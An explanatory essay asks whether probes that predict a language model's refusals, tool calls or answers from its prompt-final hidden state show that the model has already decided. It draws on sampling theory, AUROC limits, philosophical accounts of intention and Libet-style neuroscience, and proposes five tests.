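# Whether predicting a language model's behaviour before it writes shows that it has already decided

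## How a response is sampled and what can be read before it starts

A language model writes its response in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. Before writing the first piece, the model processes the whole prompt, which produces long lists of numbers. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the model will, for example, refuse a request, use a piece of software or answer yes. The predictions are often right, and in 2025 and 2026 a dispute arose over whether this shows that the model had already decided what to do.

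*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example. A user types "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it responds. The model can use tools by writing commands in a fixed format for other software to run, but its only tool here sets the playback volume. The study's main probes estimate the probability of a tool call from the model's internal numbers just before the first word of reasoning. For this request, the estimate was 0.16. Qwen3-4B then wrote a paragraph noting that it had no function for playing audio, and told the user that it could not play the song.

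Being able to predict that the model would not make the call does not by itself show that it had decided against the call before it began to reason, or that its paragraph of reasoning merely justified a choice already made. A person who read the request and the tool list could have made the same prediction without looking inside the model.

### From the prompt to the first token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, explains that the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, rather than choosing among whole sentences.

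To get those scores, the model passes the prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. The layers use an operation called attention, which lets each position take in information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones, weighted by relevance. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy prompt "refund order please", the last position puts 44 percent of its attention on "order", 31 percent on "refund" and 25 percent on itself.

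The hidden state at the last token of the prompt can therefore draw on everything in the prompt and on nothing in the response. This is the prompt-final state, and most of the evidence in the dispute comes from it. There is one such vector per layer. The vector at the top of the stack has an immediate use: the model multiplies it by a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, adds a constant, and so obtains that token's score, $z$. (Papers often call these scores logits.) A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

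$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting of the decoder, the procedure that picks the token. Dividing the scores by a small $T$ widens the gaps between them and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while a large $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which a customer-service model has four possible next steps. They treat each step as a single token, although a real tokenizer would split the names into several.

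| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The hidden state and the scores are the same in all three columns. The columns differ only in a decoder setting, which isn't part of the hidden state. Changing that setting lowers the chance of the leading action from 87 to 45 percent.

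Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. In this example, it would look up the order every time. In principle it gives one response per prompt, but commercial services can still give different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Hydari and Iqbal note that if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in score can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ.

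### The loop, and what carries over

After the decoder picks a token, the system appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the response ends. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "So long and thanks for". The most probable next word is "all", at 0.44, followed by "the", at 0.33. If the decoder draws "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. Drawing another word would give different probabilities for the next position.

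The number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations that are just 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish with negligible probability, and many of the sensible ones differ only in wording. But when the text is a command to a tool, changing one token can change what the software does.

The same loop produces chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, either because it is prompted to or because training has made it habitual. Each token of that reasoning becomes input for everything after it, including the answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling over many tokens is enough to make two chains of thought differ, so the variation does not require any hidden search inside the network.

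Apart from the text, the model keeps some of its intermediate results from one step to the next, for speed. At each layer, attention uses two vectors per position, a key and a value, which the model computes directly from the hidden state there. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, stores the keys and values, and then adds one new pair per layer and attention head for each token it generates. This store, called the key-value cache, lets the model use what it computed from the prompt when it generates later tokens.

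The cache keeps whatever the model computed at the end of the prompt available throughout the response, so in one sense it could hold a private plan. But its only source of information is the text. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states formally that, for a fixed model, the keys and values are a deterministic function of the tokens so far, so any randomness in them comes from the tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) adds that the next internal state depends only on the current one and the incoming token. An engineer could delete the cache halfway through a response, feed the same text back in, and recover the same state, apart from rounding differences.

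If we run the same prompt through the same model a hundred times, the prompt-final state is the same each time, even when the responses differ. Any probe that reads only this state must therefore give all hundred responses the same score.

The one-way flow of attention also makes the prompt-final state attractive as evidence. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a viewer for hidden states, stresses that states at the question's tokens cannot contain anything copied from reasoning the model has not yet written. The viewer uses "lenses", which translate a hidden state into the words it makes most likely. In one example with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, a lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, well before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. On at least some questions, then, some information about the answer can be read before the response starts.

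### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers can use a lens to look only for words, but they can use a probe to look for any property of the finished response that they can label, such as a refusal, a tool call or a final answer. Here, "outcome" means that property, and a "pre-generation probe" is a probe that predicts it from the prompt-final state.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, show the procedure with multiple-choice questions. One asks whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it, and the prompt ends with "Explanation:". Llama-3.1-8B writes a couple of sentences about bone cells and then gives its answer, B. The researchers save the 18th layer's hidden state at the prompt's final colon and label it B. They do this for many questions and fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. The label is the model's answer even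 when that answer is wrong, so if the model had incorrectly answered A, the label would have been A.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Esakkiraja and colleagues fit a separate probe for each combination of layer and position that they sample. They use logistic regression, which converts the sum $u$ into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a simpler method in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They average the prompt-final states that preceded a "yes", average those that preceded a "no", and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new prompt scores high if its state points in that direction.

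A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can memorize those examples, so researchers score it on prompts it has not seen. Cox and colleagues train on 500 examples per task and test on another 500. They also sample the model's responses at temperature 0.7, so each label describes only one draw, and another draw from the same prompt might have received the other label.

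The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test prompts for which the probe predicts the right outcome. When one outcome is common, accuracy makes a probe look better than it is. In When2Call, a set of test questions that Esakkiraja and colleagues use, a tool call is the correct action in about 57 percent of cases. If a model always acted correctly, a probe that ignored the hidden state and always predicted a call would be about 57 percent accurate.

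Many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two prompts led to tool calls and the probe scored them 0.9 and 0.4, while two others led to no call and scored 0.6 and 0.1. The tool-call prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 is only 50 percent, because the probe misclassifies the prompts scored 0.4 and 0.6. Both AUROC and accuracy measure how well the probe separates different prompts, not how often the model would call a tool if it answered the same prompt many times.

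The meaning of a probe's score also depends on when the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026) distinguishes probes applied before the reasoning, during it and at its end, and warns that the state at the end may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. A high score at the end is therefore weak evidence that the information was present at the start. A probe applied before generation avoids this particular problem.

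### Resampling and steering

Resampling means generating many responses from the same prompt, with the same decoder settings, and counting the outcomes. The counts estimate the outcome distribution, which is the probability of each outcome given that prompt and those settings. If 80 of 100 responses contain a tool call, the estimated probability of a call is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04. A researcher who saw only one response, and found a tool call in it, could not tell whether the model calls the tool every time or only most of the time. Researchers can also keep the first part of a response fixed and generate the rest repeatedly, to see how the probabilities change as the response gets longer.

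Steering changes the hidden states themselves. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the same difference of averages that serves as a probe, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines which outcome the push favours, and its size determines how strong the push is. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction may have some influence on the outcome, though a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Cox and colleagues therefore compare their results with those from random vectors of the same length at right angles to $v$. They add the vector at every token after the prompt, which leaves the prompt-final state unchanged. Esakkiraja and colleagues steer both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes.

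Based on evidence from probes and steering together, Cox and colleagues describe the model's answer as "pre-committed", and Esakkiraja and colleagues say that early-encoded decisions shape the reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a readable answer does not show a settled decision, because a probe may be detecting the candidate that the model is about to name. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the point in the chain of thought where the model commits, after generation has begun.

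## What it means to say that a model has decided

A claim that a model has already decided to call a tool could mean any of four things. The weakest is that the model tends to call the tool, meaning that most responses to the prompt would contain a call but a fair number might not.

A settled outcome is a tendency so strong that the outcome's probability is close to 0 or 1. How close is a matter of convention, so a claim that an outcome is settled should include a number. Tendencies and settled outcomes are both facts about the outcome distribution, not about what inside the model produces it, and both depend on decoder settings such as the temperature.

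Someone might instead mean that a state inside the model represents the tool call and helps bring it about. This is a claim about mechanism, and counting responses can't establish it. The state has to differ according to whether a call is coming, and later computation has to make use of the difference. (When the outcome lies well ahead in the text, researchers often call this latent planning.)

The strongest claim is that the model intends to make the call. An intention also represents an outcome and helps bring it about, but it resists reconsideration as well. A model with an intention would not simply work out again at every token whether the call was a good idea.

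Each of these claims attributes more to the model than the one before, but the later claims don't imply a more certain outcome. For example, a person can intend to do something that they may well not do.

### Intention as a plan

Much current thinking about intention goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. His example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is a plan to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He could wait until Sunday to decide, but he may have little time to deliberate then, and he has to coordinate with other people, including the spouse who will meet him. So he decides in advance.

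The plan then shapes the rest of his thinking. He now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He has also arranged to see an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves the cab and the bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, then at six he will normally at least try to take one.

Someone who has decided doesn't keep reopening the question. Bratman treats this resistance as a defining feature of intention, though he doesn't think that intentions are irrevocable. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. She has to think again if she comes to believe that she can't get in, but not if she discovers another reason to see the play. If the tickets cost more than she expected but she can still afford them, whether she should reconsider depends on whether a better choice would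 be worth the trouble. It can therefore be reasonable for her to go to the theatre even though she would have chosen something else had she stopped to think.

Bratman contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote that an intention is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs. The contrast is useful for language models because they compute a new probability distribution at every token from all the text so far. If the model's state at the end of the prompt only registers which outcome the text so far makes most likely, it is an interim report, and later text can freely supersede it. To count as an intention of Bratman's kind, the state would have to keep the model to that outcome despite at least some later text that would otherwise have changed it.

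The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intentions from desires. It quotes Bratman's description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" and explains that even a person's strongest desire need not involve a commitment to act. Some philosophers reject this distinction. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. If that is right, a state that represents an outcome and drives behaviour towards it may already have much of what an intention needs.

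*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes a thought experiment which suggests that a state can guide behaviour without being an intention. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Aiming at both is still sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, and nothing favours one target over the other, so Bratman concludes that he doesn't intend to hit either one, even though each aim guides a hand. A language model could similarly have one state that pushes towards a tool call and another that pushes towards a plain reply, and a probe might find either state even though the model had decided on neither option.

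In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned Bratman's ideas into a formal logic for specifying artificial agents. They characterize commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which an agent has if it has the goal that something become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or never will. An intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the action after believing that one was about to do it. According to an online overview, *Cohen and Levesque*, the two also expect any reasonable theory to say, among other things, that agents track whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to try again if they fail.

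Few human plans meet this standard. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent "fanatically committed" if it gives up a goal only when the goal is achieved or impossible. They distinguish this from a relativized commitment, which can also end in other ways, such as when the reason for it no longer holds. Bratman's flight is an example of a relativized commitment.

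Persistence alone doesn't make a goal an intention either. Cohen and Levesque prove that persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objects that these conditions are too weak, because the theorem then implies that goals come true even if the agent never tries to achieve them (reviewed in Creel 2005, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*). So to count as an intention, a state must help bring about the outcome, not merely last until it arrives.

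### Whether a language model could have intentions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have required less before saying that a model has decided. He held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, there is no further fact about whether it really has them. He called this approach the intentional stance. Creel quotes a similar view from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who thought it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

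On this view, the contents of the hidden state matter little. Saying that a model has decided to call a tool has to help predict a wider pattern of behaviour, such as whether the model tries again when the software returns an error, or looks for another tool when the first is missing. A high probability of a tool call on a single prompt wouldn't be enough.

The usual objection is that two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Programmers have stored a good reply to everything that anyone might say to it, and it only looks replies up. Its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, yet most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads. But if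 the internal process matters for intelligence, it plausibly matters for intention too, and then behaviour alone can't show whether a model has decided.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have commitments of Bratman's kind. Someone who forms an intention then considers only options compatible with it, and so may miss a better one. Developers, however, train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn high scores. Stone and Stojnić describe the result as an approximately optimal choice, and find it unclear that such a choice involves commitment to any specific outcome.

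This argument rests on how developers train a model, which seems a weak basis for concluding what the model lacks. Training that rewards good responses could well produce a network that settles some questions early and sticks to the answers, if that improves the responses. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, treats reinforcement learning as the way modern agents plan implicitly. Experiments on particular models are more likely to resolve the question than general facts about training.

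Cano Córdoba also proposes a way to measure evidence of intention from behaviour, with accidents involving autonomous vehicles in mind. Suppose that a car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator wants to know whether it was trying to. The investigator takes the situation a few seconds earlier and computes three probabilities of a collision. $P_{\max}$ is the probability if the car had driven in the way most likely to cause one, $P_{\min}$ is the probability if it had done its best to avoid one, and $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability given the way this car actually drives. The intention quotient is

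$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{agent}} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

With values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the quotient is 0.125, which is little evidence that the car was aiming at the pedestrian. The denominator, here 0.8, is called the agency and measures how much difference the car's driving could make. When agency is low, the quotient is weak evidence about intention, whatever its value. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold as long as the goal is neither nearly out of reach nor nearly guaranteed.

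For a language model, $P_{\max}$ is 1 and $P_{\min}$ is 0, because a system free to pick any token could always write the tool call or always avoid it. The quotient is therefore just the probability of a call. With a high threshold, "committed" then means roughly that this probability becomes high and stays high, which is a settled outcome that lasts. Restricting the comparison to a narrower set of policies would change the numbers, but the evidence would still be behavioural. Cano Córdoba writes only of evidence of intention, since an agent acting at random might produce the same behaviour by chance.

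### A die, a chess player, a sum and a traveller

An outcome can be predictable without anything having decided on it. A die loaded to land on six nine times in ten has a tendency. With a heavier load, the six is settled before the throw. Someone could predict the result from an X-ray of the die, and moving the weight would change it, so the weight causes the result as well as making it predictable. But nothing in the die represents a six, and nobody would seriously say that the die had decided on one. Dennett could agree, because describing what the die wants adds nothing to the physics.

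If a chess player is in check and has only one legal move, she will make that move if she plays on. Anyone who knows the rules can predict it from the board, even before she has noticed the check and so before she has decided anything. In Cano Córdoba's terms, the best and worst policies lead to the same move, so the agency is zero and the quotient is zero divided by zero. Similarly, if a prompt ends with "Reply only with the word yes", a probe that predicts a yes from the hidden state may be detecting only that the prompt requires that answer.

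An adult will say 4 if someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. Her answer is as predictable as the chess move, though it depends on her as well as the question, since a two-year-old might say anything. But she hadn't decided to say 4 before anyone asked. She knew something that would produce the answer if she needed it, and once asked, she could still choose to make a joke instead. The lens that ranked "Canberra" first before Gemma had written anything may have detected this kind of knowledge, which isn't yet a decision about what to say.

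In the last case, someone who has decided is harder to predict than someone who hasn't. A traveller has booked a flight, told her family and arranged a cab. By any ordinary standard she has decided to go. But she would cancel if a friend fell ill or her meeting moved online, so suppose the chance that she goes is only 70 percent. Her colleague hasn't decided or even thought about the trip, but he has gone every year for twenty years, and the chance that he'll go again is 95 percent.

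Bratman's earlier paper adds that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. An observer who knew all of a person's desires and beliefs could only guess which one she would pick. Once she has picked it, she has decided just as firmly as someone whose choice was obvious.

### The same inference about human brains

Neuroscientists argued over a similar inference for decades before anyone trained a probe on a language model. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet describes his experiments of the 1980s, in which nine people flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, which Libet averaged over 40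 movements at a time. This change began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, while the reported wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain initiates the movement unconsciously.

Libet didn't conclude that a readiness potential makes movement inevitable. In another experiment, people prepared to move at a set time and then stopped themselves 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand, and a large readiness potential still appeared. Libet's method couldn't have revealed such cases for spontaneous movements, because the computer saved data only when muscle activity triggered it. So the potential might precede every movement and also occur many times without one. Tests of pre-generation probes are better in this respect, as long as they include prompts on which the model did not refuse or call a tool.

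The readiness potential also concerns whether and when a person moves, not which of two things the person does. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* stresses this difference: the potential could help cause a decision to occur without affecting which option the person picks. *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) studied the choice itself. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked, and used a changing stream of letters to report when they had made up their minds. They reported that 88.6 percent of their intentions formed within the last second before the movement. A classifier found information about their choice of button in brain activity from up to seven seconds before they were aware of choosing.

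How early a classifier can predict a choice is a separate matter from how accurately it can. Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011). They looked for places and times at which a linear classifier did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A classifier that is right 60 times in 100 can pass such a test, but would leave the choice far from settled. Each input was also a pattern estimated from all the left presses, or all the right ones, in a five-minute run, rather than from a single decision. Bode and colleagues found that the predictive patterns became more stable as the moment of choice approached, which fits a growing bias at least as well as it fits a decision made seven seconds early.

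John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, was more cautious than many people who cited it. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, he said his group didn't yet know where the final decision was made, or whether a person could still reverse a choice that these brain areas had prepared.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, a movement starts when a fluctuating quantity $x$, standing for activity in the brain, crosses a threshold. In simplified form,

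$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + c\,dW$$

Here $I$ is a weak, constant input from the instruction to move at some point, $k$ is the rate at which activity leaks away, and $c\,dW$ is random noise. Without the noise, $x$ would level off at $I/k$, below the threshold, and the person would never move. The noise makes $x$ fluctuate until it eventually crosses the threshold.

If we line up many simulated runs at the moment they cross the threshold and average them backwards in time, the average rises gradually, much like a readiness potential, although no run contains a moment at which preparation began. The rise appears because we selected stretches of noise that ended at the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on this account, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the action, close to when people say they became aware of it.

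Schurger and colleagues also tested a prediction by sometimes interrupting people with a sound and having them press the button in response. The people couldn't know when the sound would come, so they couldn't have been preparing for it. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the fastest responses still followed a slow drift in voltage that began well before the sound. On those occasions, background activity already happened to be near the threshold.

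On this model, the early part of the signal can still be predictive, because a movement soon is more likely when $x$ is high than when it is low. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that real neural noise is correlated over long periods, so its present level helps predict later levels. A classifier could use that correlation to predict a movement even if no decision had yet been made.

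Schurger's explanation can't account for a probe's success on a language model, because it relies on noise in the recorded brain activity, whereas a model's randomness enters only after the prompt-final state. But in both cases, an early signal could change the odds of an outcome before the event that settles it.

### Five tests

The cases above suggest five things to check before calling a predicted outcome a decision.

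1. Does the outcome stay the same across many responses sampled from the same prompt? This separates a settled outcome from a mere tendency, and a probe's accuracy across different prompts can't do it. A model that fails could still have an intention, as the traveller does, but nobody could then say that the outcome was fixed before the first word.

2. Does the prediction depend on the model, or would the prompt be enough? The chess player's opponent needs only the board. If a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt predicts a tool call as well as a probe does, the probe's success is no evidence of a choice by the model. It helps to compare models that respond differently to the same prompts, in the way that an adult and a two-year-old respond differently to the same sum.

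3. Does the probe predict the outcome, or only the next few words? Stone and Stojnić imagine a sycophantic chatbot that has a preference for certain words, whatever they mean in context. A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. The chatbot replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is. A probe could predict the "Yes" perfectly and contain no information about the answer.

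4. Does changing the state change the outcome? If it doesn't, the state may only accompany whatever does the work. If it does, the state has some causal role, but so does the weight in the die, so the state must also represent the outcome. The route matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, though not intentionally. A researcher who pushes a hidden state hard enough to disrupt the model may likewise get a refusal for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model normally refuses.

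5. Does the outcome survive text that the model would not have written itself? Resampling can't answer this, because it covers only continuations that the model is likely to produce. A researcher has to insert something, such as a sentence that argues for the other outcome, and see whether the model returns to the first one. On Bratman's account, an intention should withstand irrelevant remarks and many minor considerations, but give way when the model learns that the tool doesn't exist. A model that any inserted sentence can turn around has at most an interim report, and one that goes on calling a missing tool is worse than fanatical, since even a fanatically committed agent gives up on what it believes to be impossible.

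## A settled outcome and a biased distribution

Every response to a given prompt starts from the same model state at the end of the prompt, so a probe that reads this state can't predict which responses will contain a tool call. If 80 out of 100 responses do, random sampling during generation determines which ones, and the probe can at best recover the probability of a call, 0.8.

### The ceiling on a probe's accuracy

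Let $p$ be the probability of an outcome, given a prompt and the decoder settings. The probe's best policy is to predict the likelier outcome each time, which is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.8, the probe will be wrong about one response in five, however well it reads the hidden state. Over a whole set of prompts, the ceiling is the average of these values:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}[\max(p, 1-p)]$$

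Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the matching result for AUROC, in a study of whether a model's internal signals predict success on maths problems. Suppose a score depends only on the problem and the model. Then a successful attempt and a failed attempt at the same problem get the same score, and since AUROC counts a tie as half, the AUROC within a problem is exactly 0.5. Bulut splits the score for a whole test set into two parts:

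$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If researchers collect one response per prompt, $\lambda$ is zero, and the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks different prompts.

Collecting several responses per prompt doesn't help much if researchers then pool them. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied records of AI agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. More than 99.93 percent of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC still compared different tasks or different models. In their example, an agent solved one task from Django, a web framework, nine times out of ten and another once out of ten.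 A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty runs and 0.5 within each task.

Once the response has begun, hidden states can differ between samples, so a probe could in principle do better, but in these two studies it hardly did. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens whether a solution will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled across problems and 0.496 within them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed the hidden states of two coding agents after one, three, five and ten turns, and the average AUROC within a task was about 0.51 for both. For one of the agents, they could rule out values above roughly 0.55, but not a smaller effect. A model doesn't simply choose to succeed, so refusals and tool calls might become predictable sooner, but a high pooled score can't show that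 they do.

Some researchers use the probability of an outcome as the prediction target. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes pre-generation probes trained on continuous success rates rather than the result of one attempt. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) likewise treats the consistency of a model's answer over repeated runs and its answer in the current run as different targets. Only the repeated-run target is fully available to a pre-generation probe, because the current run doesn't exist yet.

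### Two populations that a probe can't tell apart

We can't tell from a probe's 90 percent accuracy how many of the outcomes are settled. Imagine two populations of prompts given to a model that can call a tool. In population A, half the prompts have a 0.9 probability of leading to a call and half have a 0.1 probability. In population B, 40 percent of the prompts always lead to a call, 40 percent never do, and the remaining 20 percent have a 0.5 probability.

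A perfect probe, one that outputs the exact value of $p$ for every prompt, would be right 90 percent of the time in both populations. In population A, it would be right 90 percent of the time on each prompt, while in population B it would always be right on four-fifths of the prompts and right half the time on the rest.

The AUROC differs slightly, at 0.90 in population A and 0.98 in population B. In population A, 90 percent of the responses with a call come from high-probability prompts, and 90 percent of those without one come from low-probability prompts. A random pair of one response with a call and one without is in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and tied with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In population B, a pair is tied only when both responses come from coin-flip prompts. Each does with probability 0.2, so 4 percent of pairs are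 tied. The rest are in the right order, which gives 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a perfect probe | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC of a perfect probe | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Prompts with a settled outcome | 0% | 80% |
| Prompts expected to give mixed outcomes in ten samples | 65% | 20% |

If a prompt counts as settled only when one outcome has a probability of at least 0.95, no prompts in population A are settled and most in population B are. Real probes are imperfect, so an AUROC of 0.90 could come from a flawed probe on population B as easily as from a perfect one on population A. We can better tell the populations apart by sampling each prompt repeatedly and counting how many prompts produce both outcomes, as in the last row of the table.

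Very high accuracy limits how uncertain the outcomes can be. Let $m$ be the probability of a prompt's less likely outcome. Apart from chance variation in a finite test set, the average of $m$ can't exceed the probe's error rate. If a probe is 99 percent accurate, the average is at most 0.01, so no more than one prompt in ten can have an $m$ of 0.1 or higher. At 90 percent accuracy, every prompt could have an $m$ of 0.1, as in population A. The limit applies only to the decoder settings that produced the test responses.

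### One hidden state at four temperatures

Suppose that a single token fixes the outcome. The model can open its response with a token that starts a tool call or with one that starts a plain reply, other tokens have negligible probability, and the call token's score is higher by 1. The probability of a call is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/T}}$$

| Decoder setting | Probability of a call |
|---|---|
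| T = 2 | 0.62 |
| T = 1 | 0.73 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 |

The hidden state is identical in all four rows, so a probe would give the same score in each. If the researchers trained the probe on responses sampled at a temperature of 1, its estimate could be exactly right at that temperature and much too high at 2.

Top-p sampling, which many decoders use, also affects the probability of a call. It keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it needs to reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. If that total is 0.8 and temperature is applied first, the decoder keeps both tokens at T = 1, because the call token's probability is only 0.73. At T = 0.5 that probability rises to 0.88, so the decoder discards the other token and the probability of a call becomes 1.

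Real outcomes usually depend on more than one token, so this formula won't predict them, and researchers have to measure the effect by sampling. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, using seven models and 2,650 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They also trained a linear probe on the prompt-final state to predict whether each model would refuse under greedy decoding. On held-out prompts, its AUROC was close to perfect, between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models.

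Howard and colleagues then sampled ten responses from each model to every prompt it had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, between 3 and 17 percent of these prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. At a temperature of 2, the range was 14.5 to 38 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 3 to 16 percent. Some of these exceptions may be labelling errors, since the panel of three classifiers used to label responses agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50. But labelling errors alone wouldn't explain why exceptions became so much more common as the temperature rose.

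Most refusals were nevertheless very stable. If a prompt had a 0.95 probability of refusal, ten samples would include at least one non-refusal about 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, far fewer than 40 percent of prompts produced one. It is often fair to call these models' refusals "settled", but the evidence for this comes from repeated sampling. A probe tested only on greedy responses would have scored the same even if half the refusals had disappeared under sampling.

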